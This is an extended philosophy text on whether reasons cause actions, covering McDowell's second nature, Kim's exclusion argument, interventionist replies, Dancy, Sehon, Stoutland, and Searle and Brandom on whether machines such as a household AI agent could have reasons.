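Ruth shuts the skylight by pulling on a cord. An engineer who knew how hard she pulled, how much the skylight weighed and how stiff the hinge was could work out how fast it would close. The engineer would use the same method if a gust of wind were pushing it. The force came from Ruth's muscles, which contracted because of signals from her nerves. If natural law covers each of these steps, it is hard to see which event fell under no law because freedom was operative in it. If natural law does not cover them all, somewhere in Ruth's body matter behaves as no physicist would expect. The German philosopher Ansgar Beckermann thought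 that physics would then be a weird science, with some general laws and a whole bunch of exceptions.

McDowell would prefer to say that the skylight's movement has two explanations. He has said that explaining a glass's rise in terms of particles need not rule out explaining it by saying that someone raised it. That is surely right about explanations in general, but whether a causal explanation is correct depends on what caused what. The wind does not blow because the trees wave their branches, even if everyone finds that explanation satisfying. If both explanations of the skylight's movement are correct, then Ruth's reason and the forces in her arm both caused it, and we want to know how the two causes are connected.

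McDowell agreed that this was a good question. He said in his reply to Macdonald that free actions can't be independent of what goes on inside our bodies, which science can surely explain. Elsewhere he distinguished what enables us to do something from what doing it consists in. Ruth needs working nerves to respond to the rain, but responding to it as a reason is not just having nerves that work in a certain way. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle whether Ruth could have stayed in her chair if everything in her body had been exactly the same. According to *Self-Determining Subjectivity*, Richard Gaskin found McDowell's account of how reasons cause things merely negative. That seems fair, since McDowell explains what this kind of causing does not require but says much less about how it works.

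### Second nature

McDowell answered the charge that he had made reasons supernatural mainly with the idea of second nature. He took it from Aristotle's account of how people become good. A child may at first share her cake because her parents tell her to. If they bring her up well, she comes to see for herself that her friend's having none is a reason to share. Aristotle used the term "practical wisdom" for this ability to see what a situation requires. McDowell thought we learn to respond to reasons of every kind in much the same way, mainly by learning a language and growing up in a tradition. He used the German word *Bildung* for this upbringing.

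Human beings are born able to learn to respond to reasons, though not yet able to do so. In Willaschek's volume McDowell compared this learning with going through puberty, since both are part of growing up normally. On his view the ability is therefore natural, even if natural science can't make sense of what we do with it. Fodor objected that it wasn't enough to tell people that they could get some second nature "at the Bildung store", and that McDowell had to explain how it could be natural.

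A second nature is a way of being that an animal acquires through something like training. A dog that has learned to roll over on command has one, and McDowell thought that its rolling over was no harder for science to explain than its chasing a squirrel. So having a second nature is not enough for acting on reasons. It also doesn't guarantee that a person will judge reasons correctly, because vices are second nature as much as virtues are, and a bad upbringing can teach someone to see reasons where there are none.

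McDowell was concerned with responding to reasons *as* reasons. He accepted that a cat is aware of its prey and knows things about its surroundings. But Ruth, unlike her cat, can ask whether the sound on the shed roof is good evidence of rain, or whether getting wet is so bad, and can change her mind because of the answers. Macdonald explains that McDowell thought a reason would have no more authority over us than any other cause if we couldn't reflect in this way.

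Macdonald wondered why science should stop there, and suggested that biologists might explain rationality too, by extending the idea of function. Biologists already distinguish how things ought to work from how they do work. A heart that doesn't pump blood fails at its function, which it has because pumping helped earlier animals survive. Learning by reward is also a kind of selection, as Dretske's cat shows, and it plays a part in human upbringing.

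McDowell accepted the point about hearts. He admitted that in *Mind and World* he had described biology poorly by writing as if everything outside the space of reasons fell under laws. From then on he contrasted explanation by reasons with everything that natural science explains, whether by laws or by functions. But he denied that he had to prove that functions couldn't explain rationality. This is disappointing, because he could have argued that a heart can fail to pump but can't ask whether it ought to, so Macdonald would have to show how selection could produce a creature that questions the standards it was selected to meet.

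### What this implies for an artefact

McDowell's remarks about second nature concern people and other animals, and applying them to machines takes some inference. Several of them are relevant:

- We become able to respond to reasons by learning a language and joining a social practice.
- Thinking is part of the life of an animal, and we lose sight of it if we look only at what happens inside the animal's head.
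- A child can pick up a rule from a few examples because she shares a human nature and a way of life with her teachers.
- Genuine rationality is different from "mechanical rationality".

He also suggests in a note to his 1999 paper that sentience may not be as separate from sapience as some people think, though he doesn't argue for it there.

The rain sensor clearly fails these tests. The language-model agent that runs Ruth's house is a harder case, since it works with language it acquired from humans. But acquiring language this way doesn't establish that it has a second nature of the right sort. McDowell's dog shows that training isn't enough, and he thought upbringing develops the abilities of a creature that already perceives things and has a life of its own. Drawing sensible inferences wouldn't be enough either. McDowell was unhappy with the attempt by Robert Brandom, his colleague at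 Pittsburgh, to explain what thoughts are about by the inferences that connect them.

His 2006 view about laws seems to give a more direct argument that the agent doesn't act for reasons. If events in which freedom is operative do not fall under natural law, and everything a computer does falls under it, then a computer never does anything for a reason. Adding a random element to its choices would not change this, because acting by chance isn't acting freely. But the same inference may exclude people too. McDowell thought it plausible that natural law governs the machinery that enables us to think, yet he didn't conclude that we never act for reasons. Someone could likewise say that laws govern the agent's circuits but not what it does. To rule this out, McDowell would have to rely on what he said about lives and upbringing rather than on the laws that govern the circuits.

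## Later challenges to the causal view, 1989 to 2019

McDowell did not explain how Ruth's reason and the forces in her arm could both make the skylight shut. The American philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued from 1989 onwards that they could not, unless the reason was itself something physical. Kim wanted to keep Davidson's idea that beliefs and desires cause actions, but thought it was incompatible with the view that the mind is irreducible. Other critics of Davidson instead denied that citing someone's reason is a way of citing a cause.

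### The exclusion argument

Ruth shut the skylight because her brother was playing the trumpet and she wanted some quiet. When she came to believe that he was playing, her brain went into a state that realised this belief, as philosophers put it. Applied to her, Kim's argument runs as follows:

1. Ruth's belief is not identical with the brain state that realises it, although she could not have believed something else without some difference in her brain.
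2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of Ruth's arm is a physical event, and her brain state is sufficient for it.
3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else at that time also causes it, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two bullets reach a man's heart together and either would have killed him.
4. Ruth's arm movement is not overdetermined in this way.
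5. So Ruth's belief did not cause her arm to move.

The third step is the exclusion principle. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* reports Kim's view that once we have a full cause of something, it seems to rule out any independent candidate cause. For example, an investigator who learns that a faulty wire was enough to start the fire will normally stop looking for an arsonist.

Kim didn't want to conclude that beliefs do nothing. He thought we should avoid the conclusion by rejecting the first step, because if the belief simply is the brain state, there is only one cause and nothing to exclude. His target, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* explains, was nonreductive physicalism, which holds that mental causes depend on physical ones but are distinct from them. (Nothing in the argument is special to brains, so anyone who uses it to show that a language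 model's mechanism rules out its having reasons must explain why Ruth's doesn't.)

Davidson seems to escape at the first step too, since he held that Ruth's noticing the trumpet is an event in her brain. But we can still ask which features of that event mattered to what it caused. In Ernest Sosa's example, a loud shot kills someone, but its loudness has nothing to do with the death. If physical laws settle what Ruth's noticing leads to, its being a noticing *of the trumpet* may be just as irrelevant to its effects. Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, described the problem this raises for Davidson. If psychological descriptions are irrelevant to the causal explanation of what people do, it is hard to see how someone's having a particular reason can count as causing her action.

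### Explaining an effect without producing it

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered a compromise, set out in general form in *Program explanation* (1990). Pettit's example is a sealed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. Particular molecules crack the glass by hitting it hard enough at a weak spot. The boiling is not a further impact on the glass, but it makes it more or less certain that some molecules, if not these, will crack it in this way.

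Jackson and Pettit said that the boiling "programs for" the crack. They were thinking of a computer program, which ensures that a certain result appears on the screen, although the circuits alone produce it. In the same way, Ruth's belief and desire ensured that some process in her nerves would get her out of her chair. A physiologist who described only the actual process would miss the fact that many other processes would have had the same result.

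This also gives an answer to Davidson's "because" challenge, which was to say what makes the trumpet Ruth's reason when she also wanted a dry floor. The process that moved her realised her wish for quiet, not her wish for a dry floor. But on this answer, as Kim had said, only processes in the nerves produce the movement. Ruth's belief guarantees that something else will move her arm, whereas a causalist might want the belief itself to move it.

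### Red and scarlet

Stephen Yablo, another American philosopher, denied in 1992 that the belief and the brain state compete as causes. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) sets out his best-known example. A pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck only at red targets, sees a scarlet one and pecks. Did she peck because it was red or because it was scarlet?

The target's being scarlet was sufficient for the pigeon Sophie to peck it, so by the exclusion principle its being red caused nothing. Yablo thought that its being red, rather than its being scarlet, caused the peck. "Because it was scarlet" is too specific, since it suggests that Sophie might have ignored a crimson target. The redness is proportional to the peck, meaning that it includes everything that mattered and nothing else.

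Being scarlet is a way of being red, so redness is not a second thing added to the scarlet, as the second bullet is added to the first. If Sophie had learned to peck only at patches that were both red and round, being red and round would be enough to make her peck, but nobody would conclude that the redness made no difference.

Yablo proposed that a brain state is to a belief as scarlet is to red. But nothing can be both scarlet and crimson all over, whereas two physical states that realise the same belief need not exclude each other in this way. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues on this and other grounds that mental and physical properties cannot be related as a colour is to its shades. This seems a fair criticism of the analogy, but it does not affect the idea that a cause should be no more specific than its effect requires, which interventionists reached without using the analogy.

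### Changing the belief and changing the brain

Woodward's interventionism asks what would happen if we changed the supposed cause alone. In 2009 List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, used a test of this kind to evaluate Kim's argument. For them, F causes G if two things are true:

- In any relevantly similar situation with F, G happens.
- In any relevantly similar situation without F, G does not happen.

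Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. The cause of the recovery was a dose of at least 150 mg. The first half of the test rules out "a dose above 50 mg" as too vague, because 100 mg is above 50 mg and cures nobody. The second half rules out "a dose of exactly 150 mg" as too specific, because without that exact dose the patient might have taken 200 mg and recovered anyway.

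Now take Ruth, and suppose for the moment that the rain alone would not have got her up.

| | What Ruth believes | Pattern in her neurons | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | He is playing | A | Shuts the skylight |
| Change the belief | He has stopped | Some pattern that realises this belief | Stays in her chair |
| Keep the belief, change the neural detail | He is playing | B | Shuts the skylight |

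Her belief passes both halves of the test. Pattern A passes the first half but fails the second, because without it she would probably have had pattern B, or something like it, and would still have got up. So her belief caused the action and pattern A did not, even though it was sufficient for the action. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

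But if Ruth gave the cord an odd little twist that only pattern A could produce, then pattern A, not her belief, would be the cause of the twist. List and Menzies conclude that whether a mental cause excludes a physical one, or the reverse, or neither, depends on the facts about the system. So we can't know the exclusion principle just by thinking about what causation is, as Kim supposed we could.

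Woodward's own example comes from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech, where researchers recorded single neurons in a part of the monkey brain that encodes plans to reach. A program used those recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The prediction used average firing rates, and very different sequences of firing can have the same average.

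This makes the third row of the table plausible but doesn't test it directly, because Andersen's group recorded the neurons and did not swap one firing pattern for another while holding the monkey's intention fixed. The recordings also suggest a reply on Kim's behalf. If each intention goes with a distinctive average firing rate, then that rate, which is a physical property, passes the proportionality test as well as the intention does. Proportionality would count against the detailed pattern but would not favour the intention over the rate. Whether the intention and the rate are two causes or one depends on whether they are identical, which is the question Kim wanted to press.

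### What Kim's defenders answer

Kim replied that he had never meant causation in the interventionists' sense. He meant generation or production, which he called "a stronger relation than mere counterfactual dependence". Perhaps Ruth would have stayed in her chair if she had not believed that her brother was playing, but Kim wanted to know what produced her movement.

List and Menzies complained that Kim never said what production is. They argued that if it means only being reliably sufficient for something, it is not causation. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is certain not to get pregnant, but the pill is not the cause. They are right about sufficiency, but Kim could fairly answer that he didn't mean sufficiency by production. A moving billiard ball produces motion in another by transferring some of its own, whereas the pill transfers nothing that keeps the man from becoming pregnant.

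*Nonreductive physicalism or emergent dualism* defends Kim's argument as basically sound, but holds that it depends, though Kim did not acknowledge this, on a view of causes as things that exercise powers. By contrast, Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, examines the main theories of causation and concludes that the argument and its premises fit none of them well.

Another reply concerns the word "alone" in the interventionist test. Nobody can change what Ruth believes and leave her brain exactly as it was, because her belief depends on her brain. So perhaps the change of brain state, not the change of belief, keeps her in her chair. Woodward answers that the test requires us to hold other possible causes fixed, but not whatever the belief consists in. Similarly, we can't make a target stop being red without changing its exact shade, but this is no objection to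 saying that Sophie responds to red. The answer is convincing, but only if we already think the belief is related to the brain state in roughly the way red is related to its exact shades.

Kim's critics also disagree with one another. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two objections to List and Menzies's account, develops an alternative from Yablo's work, and questions whether they have shown the exclusion principle to be false of causes that make a difference. Beebee is fairly confident that some defence of mental causes succeeds, and thinks Woodward's is the most likely to.

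None of this answers Davidson's challenge. Kim did not offer a different account of what makes the trumpet Ruth's reason. If his argument worked and we refused to reduce beliefs to brain states, neither the trumpet nor the rain would play any causal role, and nobody could say why one of them was her reason. That is a ground for rejecting either irreducibility or the exclusion principle, and we can reject either without giving up causalism. Interventionists reject the exclusion principle, but they still face the problem with backup causes that Skow's broken window showed.

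### Dancy and the reasons that are facts

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy thought that the whole discussion had misidentified people's reasons for acting. In *Practical Reality* (2000), he argued that Ruth's reason is something about the world, such as the fact that her brother is playing, rather than a pair of mental states, as Davidson had said.

Dancy's main argument rests on what he called the normative constraint. It must be possible to act for a good reason, so whatever moves us to act must be the kind of thing that can favour acting. The noise favours shutting the skylight. Dancy argued that if what moves Ruth is always a mental state, she never acts for the reason that favours her action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers now agree with him that motivating reasons are not mental states.

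One reply to Dancy is that a mental state need only match a good reason, not be one. On this view, Ruth acts for a good reason if the content of the belief that moves her is the fact that favours what she does. But anyone who gives this reply comes close to admitting that we ordinarily call the fact, or the content, her reason.

False beliefs are harder for Dancy. When the neighbour's sprinkler fooled Ruth, there was no rain, so no fact about rain could have been her reason. There seem to be three things one could say:

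- She had no reason, only an apparent one. This is Alvarez's suggestion. It means that Ruth acts for a reason when it rains and not when the sprinkler is on, although she thinks and does the same things in both cases.
- Her reason was what she believed, true or not. Dancy says this. The philosopher Peter Unger objected that it is inconsistent to say that a man's reason was that the store was going to close, but that it wasn't going to close.
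- What explains her action is the fact that she believed it was raining. This is true in both cases, but it takes us back to her state of mind.

Dancy accepted that on his view something that is not the case can explain an action. Usually an explanation works only if what it cites is true. If the cable did not snap, the bridge did not collapse because the cable snapped. Dancy suggested adding "as she believed" to the explanation as an aside, which tells the listener that the speaker does not vouch for the rain, without making the belief the reason. This describes well how people talk, but it is hard to see how rain that never fell could help explain why a skylight is shut, except through someone's belief in it.

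True beliefs raise a problem too. Suppose a man glances at a clock that shows five and sets off for an appointment. The clock has stopped, but by luck it really is five. He believed the fact, and it favoured leaving, but several philosophers deny that the fact guided him. They think he must know the fact, and not just believe it, for it to be his reason for leaving.

Ruth knew about both the trumpet and the rain, so what she knew can't explain why only the trumpet was her reason for getting up. Dancy answered Davidson that she simply acted in the light of the one and not of the other, and that this is not a difference in what caused what. He may be right that nothing more basic explains the difference, but Davidson was asking what it means to act in the light of something, and Dancy repeats the phrase. A causalist can also accept everything Dancy says about what reasons are, and add that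 Ruth's awareness of the trumpet caused her to get up.

### Sehon on purposes

Scott Sehon, in *Teleological Realism* (2005), tried to answer Davidson without appealing to causes. According to Stoutland's *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Sehon holds that we explain an action by giving the goal at which the agent directed it. The standard form is "She did this in order to do that", as in "Joan went to the kitchen in order to get some wine." The explanation cites a future state of affairs towards which Joan directed her behaviour, not an earlier state that brought it about.

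Two principles govern such explanations. Given their circumstances and what they think and want, agents act in ways appropriate for achieving their goals, and they have goals that are of value. Sehon uses these principles to decide what counts as an agent. A heat-seeking missile doesn't count as one, and a wasp probably doesn't, since its place in evolution is enough to explain its behavior. A cat does, because many things, such as eating and going outside, are plainly of value from its point of view.

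Sehon would identify Ruth's reason by asking what she would have done if her two goals had conflicted. Suppose that shutting the skylight had kept out the trumpet but sent water from a blocked gutter onto the floor. If she would still have shut it, her goal was quiet. Interventionists would count such facts about what she would have done as evidence about causes. Sehon denied that these facts are causal, because we settle them by asking which account of Ruth makes the most rational sense.

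But people sometimes act on the worse of two reasons, as Davidson had pointed out. If Ruth did, asking what would have been most sensible will give us the wrong answer about what she would have done. If we ask instead how she is actually disposed to behave, we are relying on facts about her that look causal. Stoutland makes a related point. When Sehon says that Joan would not have gone to the kitchen without the goal of getting wine, he tells us what her going depended on, and it is hard to see how that differs from telling us what produced it.

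Sayre-McCord had described a case in 1989 that raises the same problem. Somebody on a roof uses magnets to move a hollow man made of tin foil. However complicated the tin man's movements are, we could invent beliefs and desires that would make sense of them. Sehon could reply that the tin man would have done whatever the person on the roof wanted, so the goals belong to that person. That is surely right, but we know it only after finding out that the person on the roof is moving the tin man.

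Sehon had an independent argument that beliefs are not causes. Physiology, he held, will one day give a gapless causal history of Ruth's movements. If her beliefs are among the causes in that history, they must be brain states. But common-sense psychology does not reduce to physical science, so her beliefs are not brain states. They therefore explain what she does without causing it. The argument begins much as Kim's does but reaches the opposite conclusion, because Sehon was surer that beliefs are irreducible than Kim was, and less sure that they are causes. His position required him to accept that the success of common-sense psychology has no further explanation.

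### Stoutland's second kind of cause

The American philosopher Frederick Stoutland, who had once denied that reasons are causes, thought by 2007 that Sehon had the wrong idea of both causes and reasons. When Stoutland waves back at a friend across the street, his reason is that his friend waved, and he has no goal that waving would serve. Saying what he meant by moving his arm describes his action as waving, but we still need to explain why he waved.

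Stoutland argued that once we ask that, the answer is causal. He took his idea of a cause from Anscombe, who said that effects "derive from, arise out of, come of, their causes". Klaus gives money to a beggar because, as he sees it, she is poor, though he may be wrong. Without that reason, he would not have given her anything on this occasion, so his giving came from it. Her need was enough to bring about his act, but it doesn't follow that he would do the same next time, even if everything were the same. So some causal explanations rest on general laws, and others, like this one, do not.

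Kim also cited Anscombe to explain what he meant by production. If Stoutland has read Anscombe correctly, Ruth's reason can produce her action in the same sense that Kim said a reason could not, and Kim needs a further argument for reserving the word "production" for physics.

Kim held that nothing can have two complete and independent explanations, so explanations by reasons and by nerves and muscles must exclude each other unless one reduces to the other. Stoutland replied that they explain different things, because we always explain something under a description. If a man jumps from a high window, gravity explains why an object fell but not why somebody jumped. Likewise, when Klaus gives money to a beggar, neuroscience explains certain movements of his arm, and his reason explains his giving the money.

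This reply is popular, but Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, found that none of its standard versions entirely succeeds. Ruth's case shows one weakness. Her brother and an engineer may both ask, in the same words, why the skylight is shut. "She wanted some quiet" and "a force of so many newtons pulled on the cord" are both good answers, and here they do not seem to be about two different things. Stoutland had another defence, since he did not accept that physics is causally complete, but he then faces McDowell's difficulty about what happens in Ruth's arm.

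*Mechanism and purpose* offers a bolder response, arguing that some natural phenomena have two complete explanations. A mechanistic explanation shows how an effect regularly comes about, a purposive one shows how the means serve the goal, and we lose something if we replace either with the other. By contrast, *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* extends Kim's principle so that a complete physical explanation excludes even a mental explanation that depends on it.

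Stoutland agrees with Davidson on the "because" challenge: the reason for which Ruth acted is the one that produced her action. But he rejects Davidson's claim that a law of physics must underlie this, and the idea that the reason is a belief and a desire. Like McDowell, he says little about how a reason produces an action.

### What the question takes for granted

The last of these challenges concedes more to causalism than Dancy or Sehon did. Causalists say that the mental states that explain an action have both rational features and causal ones: Ruth's wish for quiet makes sense of her shutting the skylight, and it also moves her to do so. O’Brien (2018), in *Action explanation and its presuppositions*, looks at what people take for granted when they ask for and give explanations of this kind. Her argument has three steps:

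1. When someone explains an action by making rational sense of it, the rational features do the explaining, and the causal features are only presupposed.
2. If such an explanation were a kind of causal explanation, the causal features would have to do some of the explaining.
3. So it is not a kind of causal explanation.

Something can be presupposed without explaining anything. If a friend asks what Ruth had for lunch, he takes it for granted that she had lunch, and the answer "soup" does not explain why she had lunch at all. Similarly, when her brother asks why she shut the skylight, he may take it for granted that something she wanted moved her to do it. He does not yet know the point of shutting it, which he learns from the answer "I wanted some quiet."

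This fits many ordinary conversations, and it would explain why, as Anscombe and Dray both noticed, we can find such an answer satisfying without thinking about causes. It also lets someone hold that Ruth's wish caused her to act while denying that she cites it *as* a cause. But the conclusion depends on how much a causal explanation has to do. On Lewis's account, it only has to give some information about an event's causal history. If Ruth's brother assumes that whatever she mentions is what moved her, then she tells him something about that history by mentioning quiet.

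The argument is least convincing in the case Davidson began with. Suppose Ruth's brother already knows that she hates the trumpet and worries about the floor, so he sees two reasons for her to shut the skylight. He asks, "Was it the rain, or was it me?" He wants to know which reason moved her, not why shutting the skylight made sense, since both answers would explain that equally well. The causal connection is therefore what he is asking about and is no longer in the background.

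## Whether having reasons requires sentience or sapience, 1980 to 2026

O'Brien, Dancy and the causalists all assumed that Ruth can have reasons. Philosophers disagree about why she can. If having reasons requires the ability to feel, her cat may have reasons too, and the language-model agent that runs her house has none unless it is conscious. If having reasons requires concepts, the cat has none, but the agent might.

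### Searle on borrowed meaning

People say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that we talk like this because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we extend our own intentionality to them. He thought the door does not literally understand anything. Its intentionality is derived, like that of the rain sensor on Ruth's roof.

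Hardly anyone would disagree about the door. Searle's real target was a kind of program that Roger Schank and his colleagues had written at Yale to answer questions about stories. Told that a man's hamburger arrived burnt and that he stormed out without paying, it could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention this. Searle imagined doing the program's job by hand:

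1. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read.
2. Rules in English tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes.
3. Without his knowing it, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands out answers.
4. He gets so good at this that his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

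Searle imagined himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the symbols. He argued that he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, since it has nothing he lacks. A common reply is that Searle is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

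This answer is not decisive, because someone could say that a man who has memorised the rules contains a second system that understands Chinese, even though he can't tell. Searle replied that such a system would know only that one squiggle follows another, which his opponent denies.

The argument also leaves open whether understanding requires consciousness. In 1980 Searle said that anything with original intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of a brain. He already believed that only beings capable of conscious states could have original intentionality, but he admitted he did not know how to show this.

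### The connection principle

Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, argued that a state is about something in its own right only if it could in principle become conscious. He called this the connection principle. He based it on the fact that we always think of things under some aspect. Ruth can want water without wanting H₂O, if she has never heard of chemistry, although water is H₂O. In outline, the argument is:

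1. Any state with original intentionality represents its object under some aspect.
2. Facts about behaviour and nerve cells do not fully settle which aspect it is. Ruth would reach for the same glass either way.
3. While a desire is unconscious, there is nothing to it except facts about nerve cells.
4. So an unconscious desire can be a desire for water, rather than for H₂O, only because it could become a conscious desire for water.

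Searle concluded from this that cognitive scientists should look for the mechanism that produces a pattern and the function the pattern serves, instead of crediting the brain with following rules that nobody could ever become conscious of. He compared this to how explanations in biology changed after Darwin. Before Darwin, someone might have said that a plant turns its leaves to the sun in order to survive. We now say that a chemical process turns the leaves, and that plants in which this happened left more offspring.

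On this view, if something could never be conscious, we can always replace an explanation of what it does by reasons with one by mechanism and function. That seems right for the rain sensor. It would also be right for the agent, whatever it writes in the household log, if the agent could never be conscious.

It is hard to say what "could in principle" means. Searle allowed that some people might be unable to become conscious of a desire for water because something blocks it. Their desire would still count, because they have the brain state that produces a conscious desire in the rest of us. Ned Block argued that this would allow far too much to count.

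His example was a dialect of English in which "finger" has a hard *g* and "singer" does not. Speakers of this dialect who are told that to "bling" is to look under tables will call someone who does it a "blinger", to rhyme with "singer". They seem to be following a rule, though few could state it. He then imagined people who are conscious of following this rule, and whose brains are in the same state as ours when they do. Compared with them, we have a blockage that keeps us from being conscious of the rule. By Searle's own standard, our use of the rule could therefore become conscious, although it was the kind of thing Searle wanted to exclude.

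Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, looked for a version of the principle that was plausible and that cognitive scientists would have to deny. One candidate is that every unconscious mental state could itself have been conscious. They objected with the example of having a word on the tip of your tongue. You can often guess its first letter and number of syllables, so an unconscious state is already having effects. When the word comes to mind, those effects change so much that it may no longer be the same state. If it isn't, the unconscious state could never have been conscious.

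A weaker version says only that nothing could have beliefs and desires if it was never conscious at all. Fodor and Lepore found this plausible but thought it didn't threaten cognitive science, because psychologists study creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. The weaker version is the important one for machines, since it would rule out reasons in any system that is never conscious. Fodor and Lepore complained that Searle's only argument for a link with consciousness was that he couldn't think of anything else that could make intentionality original, and they asked why it couldn't be relative humidity instead.

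### Meaning that comes from experience

Terence Horgan and John Tienson gave a more positive argument in 2002. Suppose a brain in a vat has had experiences exactly like Ruth's all its life. It has never been near a skylight, but it seems to see rain running down a window overhead. The experience is mistaken, so it must be about something, and it doesn't seem to need an interpreter or any contact with windows to be about it. Horgan and Tienson thought the same was true of conscious thoughts. If you hear an ambiguous sentence first one way and then the other, your experience changes even though the sounds are the same.

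Philosophers call this phenomenal intentionality. Some, including Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici, hold that all original intentionality comes from conscious experience. They have to reject accounts such as Dretske's, on which the cat's brain state is about rain because of the function it acquired through learning. They can object that this function leaves it unclear whether the state is about rain, a drumming noise or an imminent soaking, whereas Ruth knows which of these she has in mind. That is a fair point about Ruth, but it is harder to believe that the way rain sounds to the cat settles what its brain state is about.

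The obvious objection is that many beliefs are unconscious. Ruth still believes the shed has a tin roof when she is asleep. Some perception also seems to be unconscious. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual part of the brain, say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can often guess correctly what is there. James Lackner and Merrill Garrett played people a different recording in each ear and asked them to attend to one. The listeners could report little about the other recording beyond whether the voice was a man's or a woman's, but it still affected how they understood ambiguous sentences in the one they were following.

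Defenders of the link with consciousness have several answers:

- Searle would say that these states count because they are of a kind that can become conscious. This runs into Block's objection.
- Kriegel says that an unconscious state has derived intentionality. It is about whatever an ideal interpreter, who is conscious, would take it to be about.
- Mendelovici holds that only conscious states are really about anything. When Ruth is asleep, her belief about the roof amounts to little more than her being ready to ascribe it to herself.
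- The listeners may have had an experience of the second recording that they couldn't report. Block made this point against Searle, to show how hard it is to know that a hidden state is unconscious, but Searle's allies could use it too.

Kriegel's answer is perhaps the most natural, but it makes machines harder to exclude. Suppose Ruth steps round a loose floorboard while thinking about her brother. We would say she did so because she believed it was loose, though this belief may never have been conscious. If derived intentionality is enough for that explanation, why isn't it enough when the agent shuts the skylight because of a forecast? Kriegel can reply that Ruth, unlike the agent, is conscious of other things, but he would need to show why that matters to explaining this step.

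### Brandom's parrot

Robert Brandom, McDowell's colleague at Pittsburgh, concluded that having a concept must take more than responding to the right things. Someone could train a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and it may become as reliable as Ruth. A thermometer is more reliable about the temperature than either, and even iron responds reliably to damp, by rusting.

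The parrot doesn't grasp what follows from something being red. If Ruth says a tomato is red, she is committed to the tomato being coloured and can't also say it is green all over. She may have to withdraw the claim if her brother points out that the kitchen has a red light bulb. The parrot makes the same noise but doesn't treat it as a reason for or against saying anything else.

Brandom thought of conversation as a game in which people keep score of each other's commitments and of whether they are entitled to them. Someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and others can ask her to justify it. Reasons for acting work similarly. When Ruth says that she is shutting the skylight because it is raining, she can be asked to justify both that it is raining and that shutting the skylight is a sensible response. Brandom also gave causes a role, holding that people can respond reliably to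 their own commitments to act, as they do to red things.

For Brandom, feeling is not enough for having reasons. A cat can feel the rain, but nobody can ask it to justify running for the shed. It isn't obvious that feeling is necessary either, since a commitment is rather like a debt, which a person can have without feeling anything about it.

If a patient trainer taught the parrot to add "so it's coloured", the parrot would only have learned one more trick. To show that it grasped the inference, it would have to apply it to new cases and give up its conclusions when it lost its grounds for them. We could test the household agent in the same way. Suppose it shut the skylight because it had the forecast for another town, and Ruth's brother tells it about the mistake. It might apologise and correct the log, but Brandom's account suggests looking at what else it does, such as whether it reopens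 the skylight and cancels the message telling Ruth to take an umbrella.

Even if the agent does all this, it is unclear whose commitment it was. If the floor is ruined, Ruth's brother will probably complain to the company that sold the agent, much as he would about a faulty boiler. People might come to treat the agent as answerable, but Brandom distinguished being committed from merely being taken to be committed, and his account doesn't make it easy to say which would be true of the agent.

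### Animals and infants

A baby reaching for her bottle and a cat running for the shed cannot say why they do it. Yet both seem to be acting for a reason, and it would be odd to class the baby's reaching with a sneeze.

According to Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, the prevailing view used to be that action requires reason and reason requires language. Wong calls this view chauvinistic because it turns the conditions for healthy adult agency into conditions for any agency. He separates the question of whether a behaviour is an action from the question of whether the system is an agent at all. Philosophers have mostly ignored the second question because nobody doubts that adults are agents, but it does arise for babies. A baby may become an agent at some point, or she may already be one and gain more control as she grows.

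Wong mentions primitive agency, which does not require reasons. Someone who agrees with Brandom could then say that the baby acts, though not for a reason. But this does not settle what kind of explanation "she is reaching because she wants the milk" is.

Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, traces the problem to an idea that Brandom and McDowell inherited from Wilfrid Sellars, that having a concept means having mastered the use of a word. They drew different conclusions from it:

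- **Brandom** wanted concepts to mark what is distinctive about rational beings, so he denied them any role in experience. On this view, when Ruth hears the rain, her hearing can prompt the judgement that it is raining but can't be her reason for it.
- **McDowell** thought that her experience could itself give her a reason to believe that it is raining. He therefore held that concepts are already at work in what she hears.

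Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher best known for doubting that computers could think, argued that McDowell had made experience too intellectual. He pointed to skills that people exercise without thinking. One of his examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who lost the ability to make an easy throw to first base once he started thinking about how he did it. McDowell replied that people can be guided by reasons without stepping back to reflect on them. That seems true of Ruth when she gets up at the first drop of rain, since she can say why if anyone asks, but it doesn't help with the baby, who can't.

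Dreyfus challenged other philosophers to explain how our conceptual abilities grow out of the ones we share with infants and animals. McDowell rejected the challenge, and Temple thinks Brandom would too. Temple would not require language for having concepts. Following Elisabeth Camp, he holds that an animal has concepts if it can freely recombine its representations to solve problems. For example, a cat might learn that rain on the tin roof means a soaking, and separately that the shed door sticks in wet weather. If it combined the two and ran to the porch instead of the shed, it would have concepts in this sense. On Temple's account, human rationality comes later, with the ability to think about one's own thoughts.

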